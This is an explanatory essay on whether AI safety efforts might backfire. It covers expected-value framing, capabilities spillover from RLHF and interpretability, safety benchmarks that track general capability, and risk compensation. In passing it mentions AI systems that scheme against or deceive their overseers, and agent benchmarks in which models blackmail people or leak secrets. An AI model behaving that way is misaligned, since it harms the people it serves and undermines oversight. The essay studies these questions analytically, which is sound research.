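# Sign uncertainty and backfire risk in efforts to reduce AI catastrophe

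## What it means for an intervention's direction to be uncertain

Sign uncertainty is serious doubt about whether an intervention's expected effect is good or bad. It can arise in any complicated situation. It has become a persistent worry among people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because some of their efforts may make one more likely.

Authors use different thresholds for a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set theirs at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The 272 experts they surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by late 2030, assuming that governments and companies carried on as before. Some of these risks involve people using AI as a weapon. Another is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting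 and largely unchecked power. A further worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them.

Much of the work against these outcomes is technical research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts it into four areas: assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that behave as intended, monitoring them once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. Other people try to influence public opinion through warnings, campaigns and election spending. AI companies also write their own policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risk as their models grow more capable. Most such practices are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions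 have begun to require some of them by law.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives, so policymakers must either wait for proof and leave society exposed, or act early and risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions". Ineffectiveness and harm are different failures, and a few definitions help to distinguish them.

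### Expected value, baseline, sign and backfire

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For an intervention, those values have to be differences from a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the intervention.

A grant for malaria nets shows why the baseline matters. The charity evaluator GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell estimates that the money will lead to the distribution of 92 million nets, 46 million of which would not otherwise be distributed. Only those 46 million are an effect of the grant, so crediting it with all 92 million would double its apparent reach.

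Baselines for AI are much harder to estimate, because they require guessing what rival companies and governments would have done. Saeri and colleagues came close to asking experts for such a baseline. Their experts rated every risk twice, once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against it. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 21% to 12%, and expected severity fell for all 24 risks. So the experts thought mitigation would reduce risk overall. This is weak evidence about any particular measure, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short, which left experts free to imagine different packages of measures. Describing the efforts as cost-effective also gave the experts little reason to imagine them going wrong.

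An intervention's sign is positive if its expected effect, compared with not doing it, is good, and negative if that effect is bad. An intervention backfires if it raises the risk it was supposed to lower, or causes another harm larger than its benefit. Because the sign depends on the expected effect and backfire depends on the actual one, an intervention can backfire despite a positive sign or turn out well despite a negative one.

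### Three invented projects

Take three projects, and measure the good or harm they do in arbitrary units.

Project A gives +1 for certain.

Project B gives +100 with probability 51% and −100 with probability 49%. Its expected value is 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = +2, twice that of A. If the chance of success is actually 49%, the expected value is −2, and the project is worse than doing nothing. Estimates in AI policy are far too imprecise to distinguish 51% from 49%.

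Project C gives +1 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%. It usually helps, but its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it is a bad idea. Experience would be slow to reveal this, because five runs would all succeed 59% of the time, and the people in charge would then feel justified in running it again. Project C would have a positive expected value only if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

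These make it easier to distinguish four situations that people tend to treat as one when they say safety work "might not help".

An effort may achieve nothing. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) points out that this is common and hard to notice. Brinkman and colleagues treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. A project can measure adoption by counting its users, citations and grants, but effectiveness against a catastrophe that has not happened is mostly invisible, and no market price can serve as a proxy. They call the result "hidden failure" and use the term for harmful projects as well as useless ones, since the two can look identical to the people running them. The two still call for different responses, because it would be worth paying to stop a harmful project, whereas a useless one only wastes its budget.

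Project B at 51%, by contrast, may well do harm but is good in expectation. The possibility that it could backfire is not by itself an objection to it, because almost any ambitious project could.

Other efforts, like Project C, are bad in expectation. The researcher Wei Dai argues that research on safety problems that company leaders and officials can already see has low or even negative expected value. Dai reasons that they are unlikely to release a system while such a problem is unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see. Whether or not the argument is correct, where it gives a negative expected value it treats the sign as known.

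Finally, some efforts have an expected value that nobody can determine. DiGiovanni cites Dai's argument and several others in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, and suspects that most AI risk work belongs in this category. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to determine the sign "without making an arbitrary call".

Suppose the most anyone can responsibly say about Project B is that its chance of success is between 45% and 55%, so its expected value is between −10 and +10. This is different from an expected value of exactly zero. If the expected value were exactly zero, a guaranteed bonus of +1 would make the project worth doing. With the uncertain range, the same bonus only shifts it to between −9 and +11, which still leaves it unclear whether to go ahead. Better information might resolve this, and deciding how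 many resources to devote to getting it is part of choosing under this kind of doubt.

### Karnofsky's odds

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people on well-defined safety projects could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" and get closer to even as one learns about more considerations.

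Karnofsky's example was alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. If a team found a way to detect whether an AI is scheming against its users, the method might draw others away from a different approach that would have worked. It might also work well enough to convince everyone that the problem is solved when it is not. Wiblin added that a small group could use better control over AI to seize power.

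Wiblin was more optimistic. He put the odds at about 60 to 40 that work on alignment, security and understanding how models work internally would, looking back in 20 to 50 years, prove to have helped rather than harmed, though he thought by far the most likely outcome was that any given piece of work would make no difference. Karnofsky mostly agreed. He said 60 to 40 is more reasonable the narrower the hoped-for effect, but most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the whole long-run future, and his more pessimistic figure referred to that goal. Because their estimates cover different outcomes, the two men disagree less than the gap between their figures suggests.

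Brinkman and colleagues paraphrase Karnofsky's remark as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, but in Wiblin's question the smaller number also covered work that turns out neutral. The odds of success also don't determine whether the expected value is positive. Project C has odds of 90 to 10 and loses on average. Calculating an expected value from 51/49 would require the sizes of the gains and losses, which Karnofsky didn't give. His figure is an experienced person's impression, given in conversation and not based on a calculation.

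Why keep working on AI, then? Karnofsky's answer is roughly the reason to prefer Project B to Project A: a slight edge on what may be the most important event in human history is worth a lot. He still ranks AI as probably the most valuable problem to work on. But he thinks that doubt about the sign cuts its lead over other causes, so that it does not win by "orders and orders of magnitude", and he would not tell someone with an outstanding opportunity in global poverty to drop it for a mediocre AI job. (His wife is a cofounder of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, so his staying there is poor evidence that the odds are good.)

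Wiblin objected that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, the chance of an improvement would surely exceed 51%. Karnofsky agreed, since errors average out over many projects. With 1,000 independent copies of Project B, the chance that the total effect is positive is about 73%, and with 10,000 it is about 98%. But if the whole field shares a mistaken belief, for example about which risk is greater, its projects are not independent. They fail together, and adding more of them makes matters worse.

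### Why malaria nets are an easier case

Distributing nets can also do harm, but people can measure the results. GiveWell used a household survey from 2023–24 to study how well nets work in the Congo. Because provinces distribute nets at different times, it could compare families who lived near one another on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. It found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell estimates that nets cut a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56% per year of effective protection, depending on the place. The range is wide, but every value in it is a benefit. No one can run a similar comparison on catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

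Nearly everyone in global health also shares the goal of having fewer children die of preventable diseases, as Karnofsky noted, whereas in AI "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of whatever one is doing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses campaign finance records to trace an example from the 2026 US elections. OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend without limit. This prompted the launch, months later, of a rival network called Public First, whose donors included Anthropic's chief executive. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single congressional candidate in New York.

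One person's goals can also conflict. Many measures against loss of control keep powerful AI in few hands, where it is easier to supervise, but this makes power concentration more likely. In a conversation with the policy researcher Helen Toner that DiGiovanni quotes, Wiblin observed that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of that risk but add one percentage point to the risk of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. People who agree on these effects could still disagree about the law's sign, because its benefit depends on how high they think the initial risk is. At 1 in 2, the law removes five percentage points of risk and adds one, so it does much more good than harm. At 1 in 1,000, it removes a hundredth of a point and adds one, so it does much more harm than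 good.

Higher stakes increase the effect of errors in the odds. If Project B's outcomes were plus or minus a million instead of plus or minus a hundred, each percentage point of error would change its expected value by 20,000.

Part of the advantage of bed nets comes from how they are judged, though. GiveWell counts the deaths they avert over a few years. Karnofsky said that if nets were judged by their effect on every future generation, the odds that they do more good than harm would also be close to 50/50. Philosophers discuss this problem as complex cluelessness. Karnofsky considers this breadth of view a bigger source of doubt than the disagreements between coalitions. AI safety work could gain some of the same clarity by aiming only to prevent a disaster in the next few decades, but it would lose the ambition that draws many people to it.

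### Routes to backfire

Most of the ways such work could do harm are fairly ordinary. Safety research can produce methods that also make AI more capable (capabilities spillover). Developers can take more risks with systems that look safer (risk compensation). Alarm about AI may persuade a government that it must develop the technology first, which can feed race dynamics, where competitors cut safety efforts to avoid falling behind. A pause in one place can shift development to another, and a badly designed rule can weaken safety or give too much power to whoever enforces it.

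## Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can hasten dangerous AI even if nobody misuses the research. Suppose a team publishes a way to make a language model follow instructions more reliably. The method makes the model more useful as well as safer, so companies adopt it. Their products sell better, the revenue pays for larger models, and systems with dangerous abilities arrive sooner. An engineer could also use an idea from the paper to design a more powerful model.

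Whether such a spillover outweighs the benefit depends on how much the research speeds up safety work and how much it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose society needs ten more years of safety research before it can handle some dangerous level of AI, and developers will reach that level in eight, leaving a shortfall of 24 months. If a result saves six months of safety research and brings the dangerous systems forward by one month, the shortfall drops to 19 months. If it instead saves one month and brings them forward by six, the shortfall rises to 29. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real research, and most of the disagreements below are about what the figures would be.

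Commercial incentives make spillovers more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's behavior by adding synthetic data to the text it first learns from. It points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low "safety tax", meaning one that is easy to build in and barely reduces general ability. A technique that improves the product is even easier to adopt. So the safety methods that reach real systems, where they can do some good, will tend to be the ones with commercial value.

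### The balance between safety and capabilities

Differential technological development is the idea that people who cannot stop a technology can still influence the order in which its parts arrive, and should try to get the protective parts before the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied it to individual research projects.

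Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who wants to improve on an existing model on some measure of safety. One new model scores higher on that measure and is otherwise no more capable. Another gets the same safety score but is also better at reasoning and ordinary tasks. The second model's effect on overall safety is less clear, though it may look like the greater achievement, because greater intelligence helps a system avoid accidents but also makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands. They call the added ability a "capabilities externality".

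Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging better how sure it should be, or by being more honest about what it knows. Knowing more facts is an increase in ability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Training on human preferences raises a similar problem. People prefer clever assistants, so a model trained to satisfy them on tasks such as summarizing and coding will tend to become cleverer. Work that makes models more capable can also make them safer. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to particular tasks, makes models both more accurate and harder to throw off with unusual inputs.

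Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure and report how much a new safety method improves the intended safety measure and how it affects a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. They did this for anomaly detection, where a system flags inputs unlike those in its training data. More accurate image models were generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy, so safety could be improved without much effect on ability.

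They also describe the goal as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a method can improve this ratio and still increase total risk. For example, a method that raises safety by 10% and capabilities by 5% could increase total risk if the extra capability is dangerous enough. Their more cautious suggestion, to avoid adding general capabilities at all, doesn't have this problem, but it rules out a lot of research. Researchers who test a method on one model also can't tell from the results what other people will later build with the idea.

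Safety research could also do harm without speeding up AI development. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a method that gives fine control over an AI system gives that control to whoever has the system. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. These assessments would catch some harms that a test of general ability would miss.

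### Learning from human feedback

The standard example of a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. After pretraining, a language model can only continue a text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, as if completing a list. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. They usually assume that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points gives A an 88% chance. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

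Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it toward the ones they judged good. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, since people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a deceptive system might do serious damage before anyone could correct it. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in these deeper problems. He thought a working version would remove that reason for ignoring them and supply parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

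OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest start they could recall for a consumer app. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic claimed that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and did as much to speed up AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

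Christiano replied that ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when most people didn't realize how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, and that OpenAI could have had nearly the same success without RLHF, by training the model to imitate good examples of dialogue.

Two comparisons bear on this, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated answers and, a few days before ChatGPT, another trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the RLHF version a real but modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that the two versions might also have differed in their underlying data. The second comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users when it appeared in early 2023. The critic attributed this to a lack of RLHF.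 But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the model badly.

Both sides also estimated the damage. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by one or two weeks. Allowing for other effects, he thought the release of ChatGPT had sped things up by one to four weeks. The critic said eight to sixteen weeks, because this money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and because of the competition it provoked. Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent,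 or a few days in total. The two estimates for ChatGPT differ by a few months at most, but all of these figures are guesses by people in the argument, not measurements.

How much a few weeks matter depends on which weeks are lost. If safety research grows steadily over time, an earlier AGI removes weeks from the end, when the field is largest and the models available are most worth studying. If safety research grows mainly in response to visible progress in AI, an earlier ChatGPT also brings forward public attention and the research that follows, so the lost weeks come from around 2018, when little safety research was happening. Christiano holds the second view. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress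 once they realized what it could do.

Christiano's other main defense is that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. A commenter objected that his work must then have been neutral, since the benefits would also have arrived anyway. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner. This is right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, so the argument can support the work only if the early years helped safety researchers more than companies. Christiano believes they did, because his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for, including debate, didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers got less out of their head start than he had planned.

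### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that continue patterns: if A was followed by B earlier in a text, they predict B when A appears again. That December, another group published H3, a new design for language models. In the standard design, the computation needed to read a text of *n* words grows with *n*², so doubling the length quadruples it. H3 reduces this to about *n* log *n*, so doubling the length little more than doubles the computation. H3's designers credited the research on induction heads with inspiring part of their analysis, as did the designers of Hyena, a successor.

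*Interpretability externalities case study* presents H3 as a real example of a spillover that people had mostly discussed in theory. H3's reach was limited. A commenter who had followed the issue knew of several papers that credited interpretability for a capabilities advance, but knew of no such advance that had been used in leading models. Clever changes to a model's structure tend to stop mattering when developers use more data and computing power. The comment dates from 2023, so it doesn't cover what later designs owe to H3.

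Another commenter considered the whole field harmful on balance, because anyone can use an insight into how models work to improve capabilities instead of alignment, and improving capabilities is easier and has far more people working on it. Someone pointed out in reply that if there are many ways to make AI more capable, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable alignment method could be invaluable because there are almost none.

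Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) disagreed about whether researchers should share their findings. Some thought they clearly should, because so few people worked on interpretability, compared with the number working on capabilities, that sharing results would help safety more. Others replied that interpretability had caused few spillovers only because it didn't work yet. One wanted tools good enough to let a person rewrite by hand the method a game-playing network had learned. Such tools would help a great deal with alignment, and about as much with building stronger systems. If this is correct, the lack of harm so far is poor evidence about what would happen if interpretability succeeded.

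*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) draws a similar conclusion while supporting the field, and asks researchers to be ready to stop publishing if their understanding starts to advance capabilities significantly. Secrecy also has a drawback, because tools improve when many people use them. One participant said they would accept AI being six months further along in five years if everyone could easily look inside their models. A middle course is to show the riskiest findings to a small trusted group first and publish the rest, but some of the same researchers doubt that anyone can tell in advance which findings are risky.

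### What "Safetywashing" measured

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers measure capabilities alongside safety. They later helped do this for much of the field in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare models, measured anything other than general ability.

They used 26 chat models, which developers had trained to converse or follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had not had this training. They collected the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they chose weights, whose squares add up to 1, to make the weighted sum of the 12 scores vary as much as possible between models. This sum, known as the first principal component, was each model's capabilities score. It accounted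 for about 71% of the variation in test scores among chat models and 78% among base models.

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relationship, and −100% the reverse order. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

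| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyped bias | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
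| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test alignment with human preferences, the target of RLHF. MT-Bench scores tracked general ability about as closely as scores on a typical capabilities test did, and those tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general ability, and that a company could present a bigger model as a safer one. The negative correlations are more alarming because the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

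None of this shows that safety research made AI progress faster. The correlations compare different models, and the simplest explanation for the high ones is that developers built larger models, which did better on almost every test. That could happen without any safety research. Finding a spillover would require comparing the same model with and without a safety method, establishing that developers adopted the method, and estimating when they would otherwise have found something as good. A low correlation doesn't rule out a spillover either, because researchers in one field can use an idea from another without the benchmark scores showing it. Ren and colleagues also didn't cover interpretability, which had no established benchmarks.

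The high correlations are better evidence of wasted effort. If a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, research on it may add little to what would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capabilities, and that researchers focus on problems that will remain as models grow.

The models tested in earlier work are now old, but later work has repeated parts of the analysis. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tracked capabilities more closely than they tracked one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capabilities was strongly negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests,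 and of whether it refuses harmless ones, did measure something separate from capabilities. The general findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. They also found that two benchmarks tended to agree when both used an AI model to grade free-form answers, even if the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. Some correlations may therefore reflect the scoring method more than any link between safety and capabilities.

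Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Scores on two tests of knowledge correlated with success at customer-service tasks (+0.60) but had no consistent relationship with safety. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior), but with 40 models the correlation shrank to −0.16. Similarly, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. Because these correlations shrank as models were added, there is reason to distrust the middling correlations from 2024, which came from only 26 models. The 2024 correlations near 80% are too large to dismiss on those grounds.

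### Two general replies

A general defense of safety research is that it makes up a small part of AI research. If safety researchers did 2% of the work and sped up AI as much per person as everyone else, stopping them all would delay a system due in five years by about five weeks. As Christiano says, their actual effect should be smaller, because most of them aren't trying to make AI more capable. He notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from Google researchers with no connection to alignment.

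But averages can mislead, because a few discoveries, such as the transformer, which came from one paper, account for much of the progress in AI. A field could produce a hundred harmless results and then one that greatly advances capabilities, so a good record is only mildly reassuring. The small share also leaves out the effect of companies that people worried about AI have founded to build it, which may well be larger than the effect of research.

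A second reply is that some safety research needs capable models. No one can study how a system deceives its overseers until a system can do it. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that capable models will be useful, but see no need for safety researchers to build them, since plenty of other people already are. In the meantime, researchers can work on neglected problems using existing models. Christiano's experience supports both sides. He found that debate and similar methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. But he also thinks the best argument against his own impact is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas suited to smaller models.

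Safety research can need capable models without needing them soon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if competition doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before it is replaced. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety. A faster pace could still help on balance if it attracted enough new safety researchers to make up for the lost time, but doubling the pace would require twice as many researchers just to do the same amount of work on each generation.

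## Safer systems and greater risk-taking

A safety method can increase danger even if it doesn't help anyone build a stronger system. Some developers may be holding back a powerful model because they fear an accident. If a new method reduces that fear, they may release the model sooner, give it more freedom to act or supervise it less. This is called risk compensation. People take more risk because a safety measure makes risk-taking seem less dangerous, which offsets some or all of the measure's benefit.

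### Evidence from cars

The best-known study of risk compensation examined car safety rules that the US government introduced in the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without these rules, compared this with the actual number, and found no overall reduction in deaths. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* summarizes the result as fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians and motorcyclists. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, suggested that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

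Peltzman no longer defends the details of his study. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls it "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules but disagree about how much.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but not nearly enough to cancel the devices' protection. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced road deaths by significantly less than the government had estimated, but found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended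 that analysis to 2019. When a state let police stop drivers simply for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Their death rate barely changed in most versions of the analysis, although it rose in some that gave more weight to populous states.

*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) suggests that compensation may be larger. Crash tests and police reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of around 10%. The paper attributes the gap to methods that ignore changes in driving and leave out everyone who avoids a crash. But part of the gap may have a simpler cause: a seat belt law affects only the people who start wearing belts because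 of it. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and a law raises their use from 50% to 70%, deaths should fall by about 12% even if nobody drives differently.

Some other safety measures seem to have provoked a stronger reaction. Winston, Maheshri and Fred Mannering found in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. In NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased accidents per race. Yan, Bayham and colleagues found in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that orders to wear masks led Americans to spend 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and to visit restaurants more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether infections rose or fell as a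 result.

Greater risk-taking usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit. The share varies a lot, but it is very unlikely to be zero everywhere, because people adjust their behavior to the danger they face. One thought experiment illustrates this with metal spikes mounted on steering wheels and pointing at drivers' chests, which would make people drive very carefully.

### When fear is the limit

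The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, asks what determines the size of the offset, using AI as an example. A toy model simpler than his illustrates the main idea.

Suppose a developer chooses the capability *c* of the system it releases. The chance of disaster is *c*/*s*, where *s* is the level of safety knowledge. The developer gets a payoff of *c* if there is no disaster and nothing if there is, so its expected payoff is *c* × (1 − *c*/*s*). When *s* is 2, choosing *c* = 1 gives an expected payoff of 0.5, while *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.5 each give 0.375. In general the best choice is *c* = *s*/2, so the developer increases capability in proportion to safety knowledge and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

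Now suppose nobody knows how to build a system with *c* above 1. Raising *s* from 2 to 4 no longer leads to a more capable system, so it cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%.

| Safety knowledge (*s*) | Best *c*, no technical limit | Chance of disaster | Best *c*, limit of 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 25% |
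| 8 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 12.5% |

Compensation therefore depends on whether fear or technology limits the developer. A developer held back by fear will use extra safety to go further, but one already doing everything its technology allows cannot.

Trammell uses a different formula, in which the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−*c*/*s*). The developer's best choice then leaves that chance at about 37% at every level of safety. With a third formula, it stays at two thirds. The chance also stays constant whenever safety work lets a developer scale up any system by the same factor without adding risk. Trammell compares capability to carrots and survival to potatoes. If a farming technology makes carrots cheaper, shoppers may buy more carrots and no more potatoes.

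The developer in the toy model is acting rationally, because without a technical limit its expected payoff doubles whenever *s* doubles. Econlib similarly points out that driving faster is a benefit, which a count of deaths leaves out. But a driver who speeds also endangers pedestrians, and a developer can endanger people who will see little of its profit.

The toy model also treats a disaster as no worse than never building the system, since both have a payoff of zero. Trammell thinks that people at an AI company would more typically prefer life without advanced AI to a catastrophe. Adding 1 to the payoff of every outcome without a disaster captures this preference. When *s* is 1, the developer now builds nothing and the risk is zero. When *s* is 2, its best choice is *c* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 25%. When *s* is 4 and there is no technical limit, it chooses *c* = 1.5, and the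 chance rises to 37.5%. Safety work backfires here because it makes building worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise have built nothing.

A technical limit eventually reverses this. If *c* can't exceed 1, the risk in the modified model peaks at 33%, when *s* is 3, and falls as *s* rises further. Trammell thinks aviation followed roughly this course. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for widespread use, further safety work greatly reduced the crashes per flight, because airlines and passengers had very little to gain from reckless flying. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win a race by going slightly faster, which may be why the offset in NASCAR seems so large.

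One reader told Trammell that AI companies didn't seem to be holding back much, and that if they never do, safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint when he wrote, but thought this could easily change. A developer whose system might bring enormous benefits or kill everyone would have a reason to hesitate, and a reason to go ahead as soon as the danger seemed smaller. Trammell took no firm position on the size of the effect in AI, but suggested that feedback training might already have increased risk-taking somewhat, by making models reliable enough for companies to feel comfortable releasing more capable ones.

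A new safety method reduces risk until developers respond to it, so it may do a lot of good if they take years to respond. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect, since a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing hasn't learned much. Outside safety work can also lead a company to do less of its own, which economists call crowding out. This could erase the benefit even if the company never builds a more capable system.

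Trammell concludes from the model that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer work that improves the safety of a system its developer would release anyway, and be warier of work that mainly makes a much more powerful system safe enough to release. The drawback, he acknowledges, is that safety work may be most neglected on the most powerful systems, where it is also less likely to duplicate what companies would do themselves.

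### Competition between developers

The political scientist Robert Trager modeled several competing companies in a 2022 working paper with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before, and the puzzle is to explain why.

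In the model, each company chooses between safer systems and better-performing ones. The breakthrough lets a company reduce risk without losing performance, or gain performance by accepting more risk than it otherwise would. A company that uses it only to improve safety may lose to a rival that uses it to improve performance. Competition can therefore eliminate the entire safety benefit, even if every company would prefer a safer industry.

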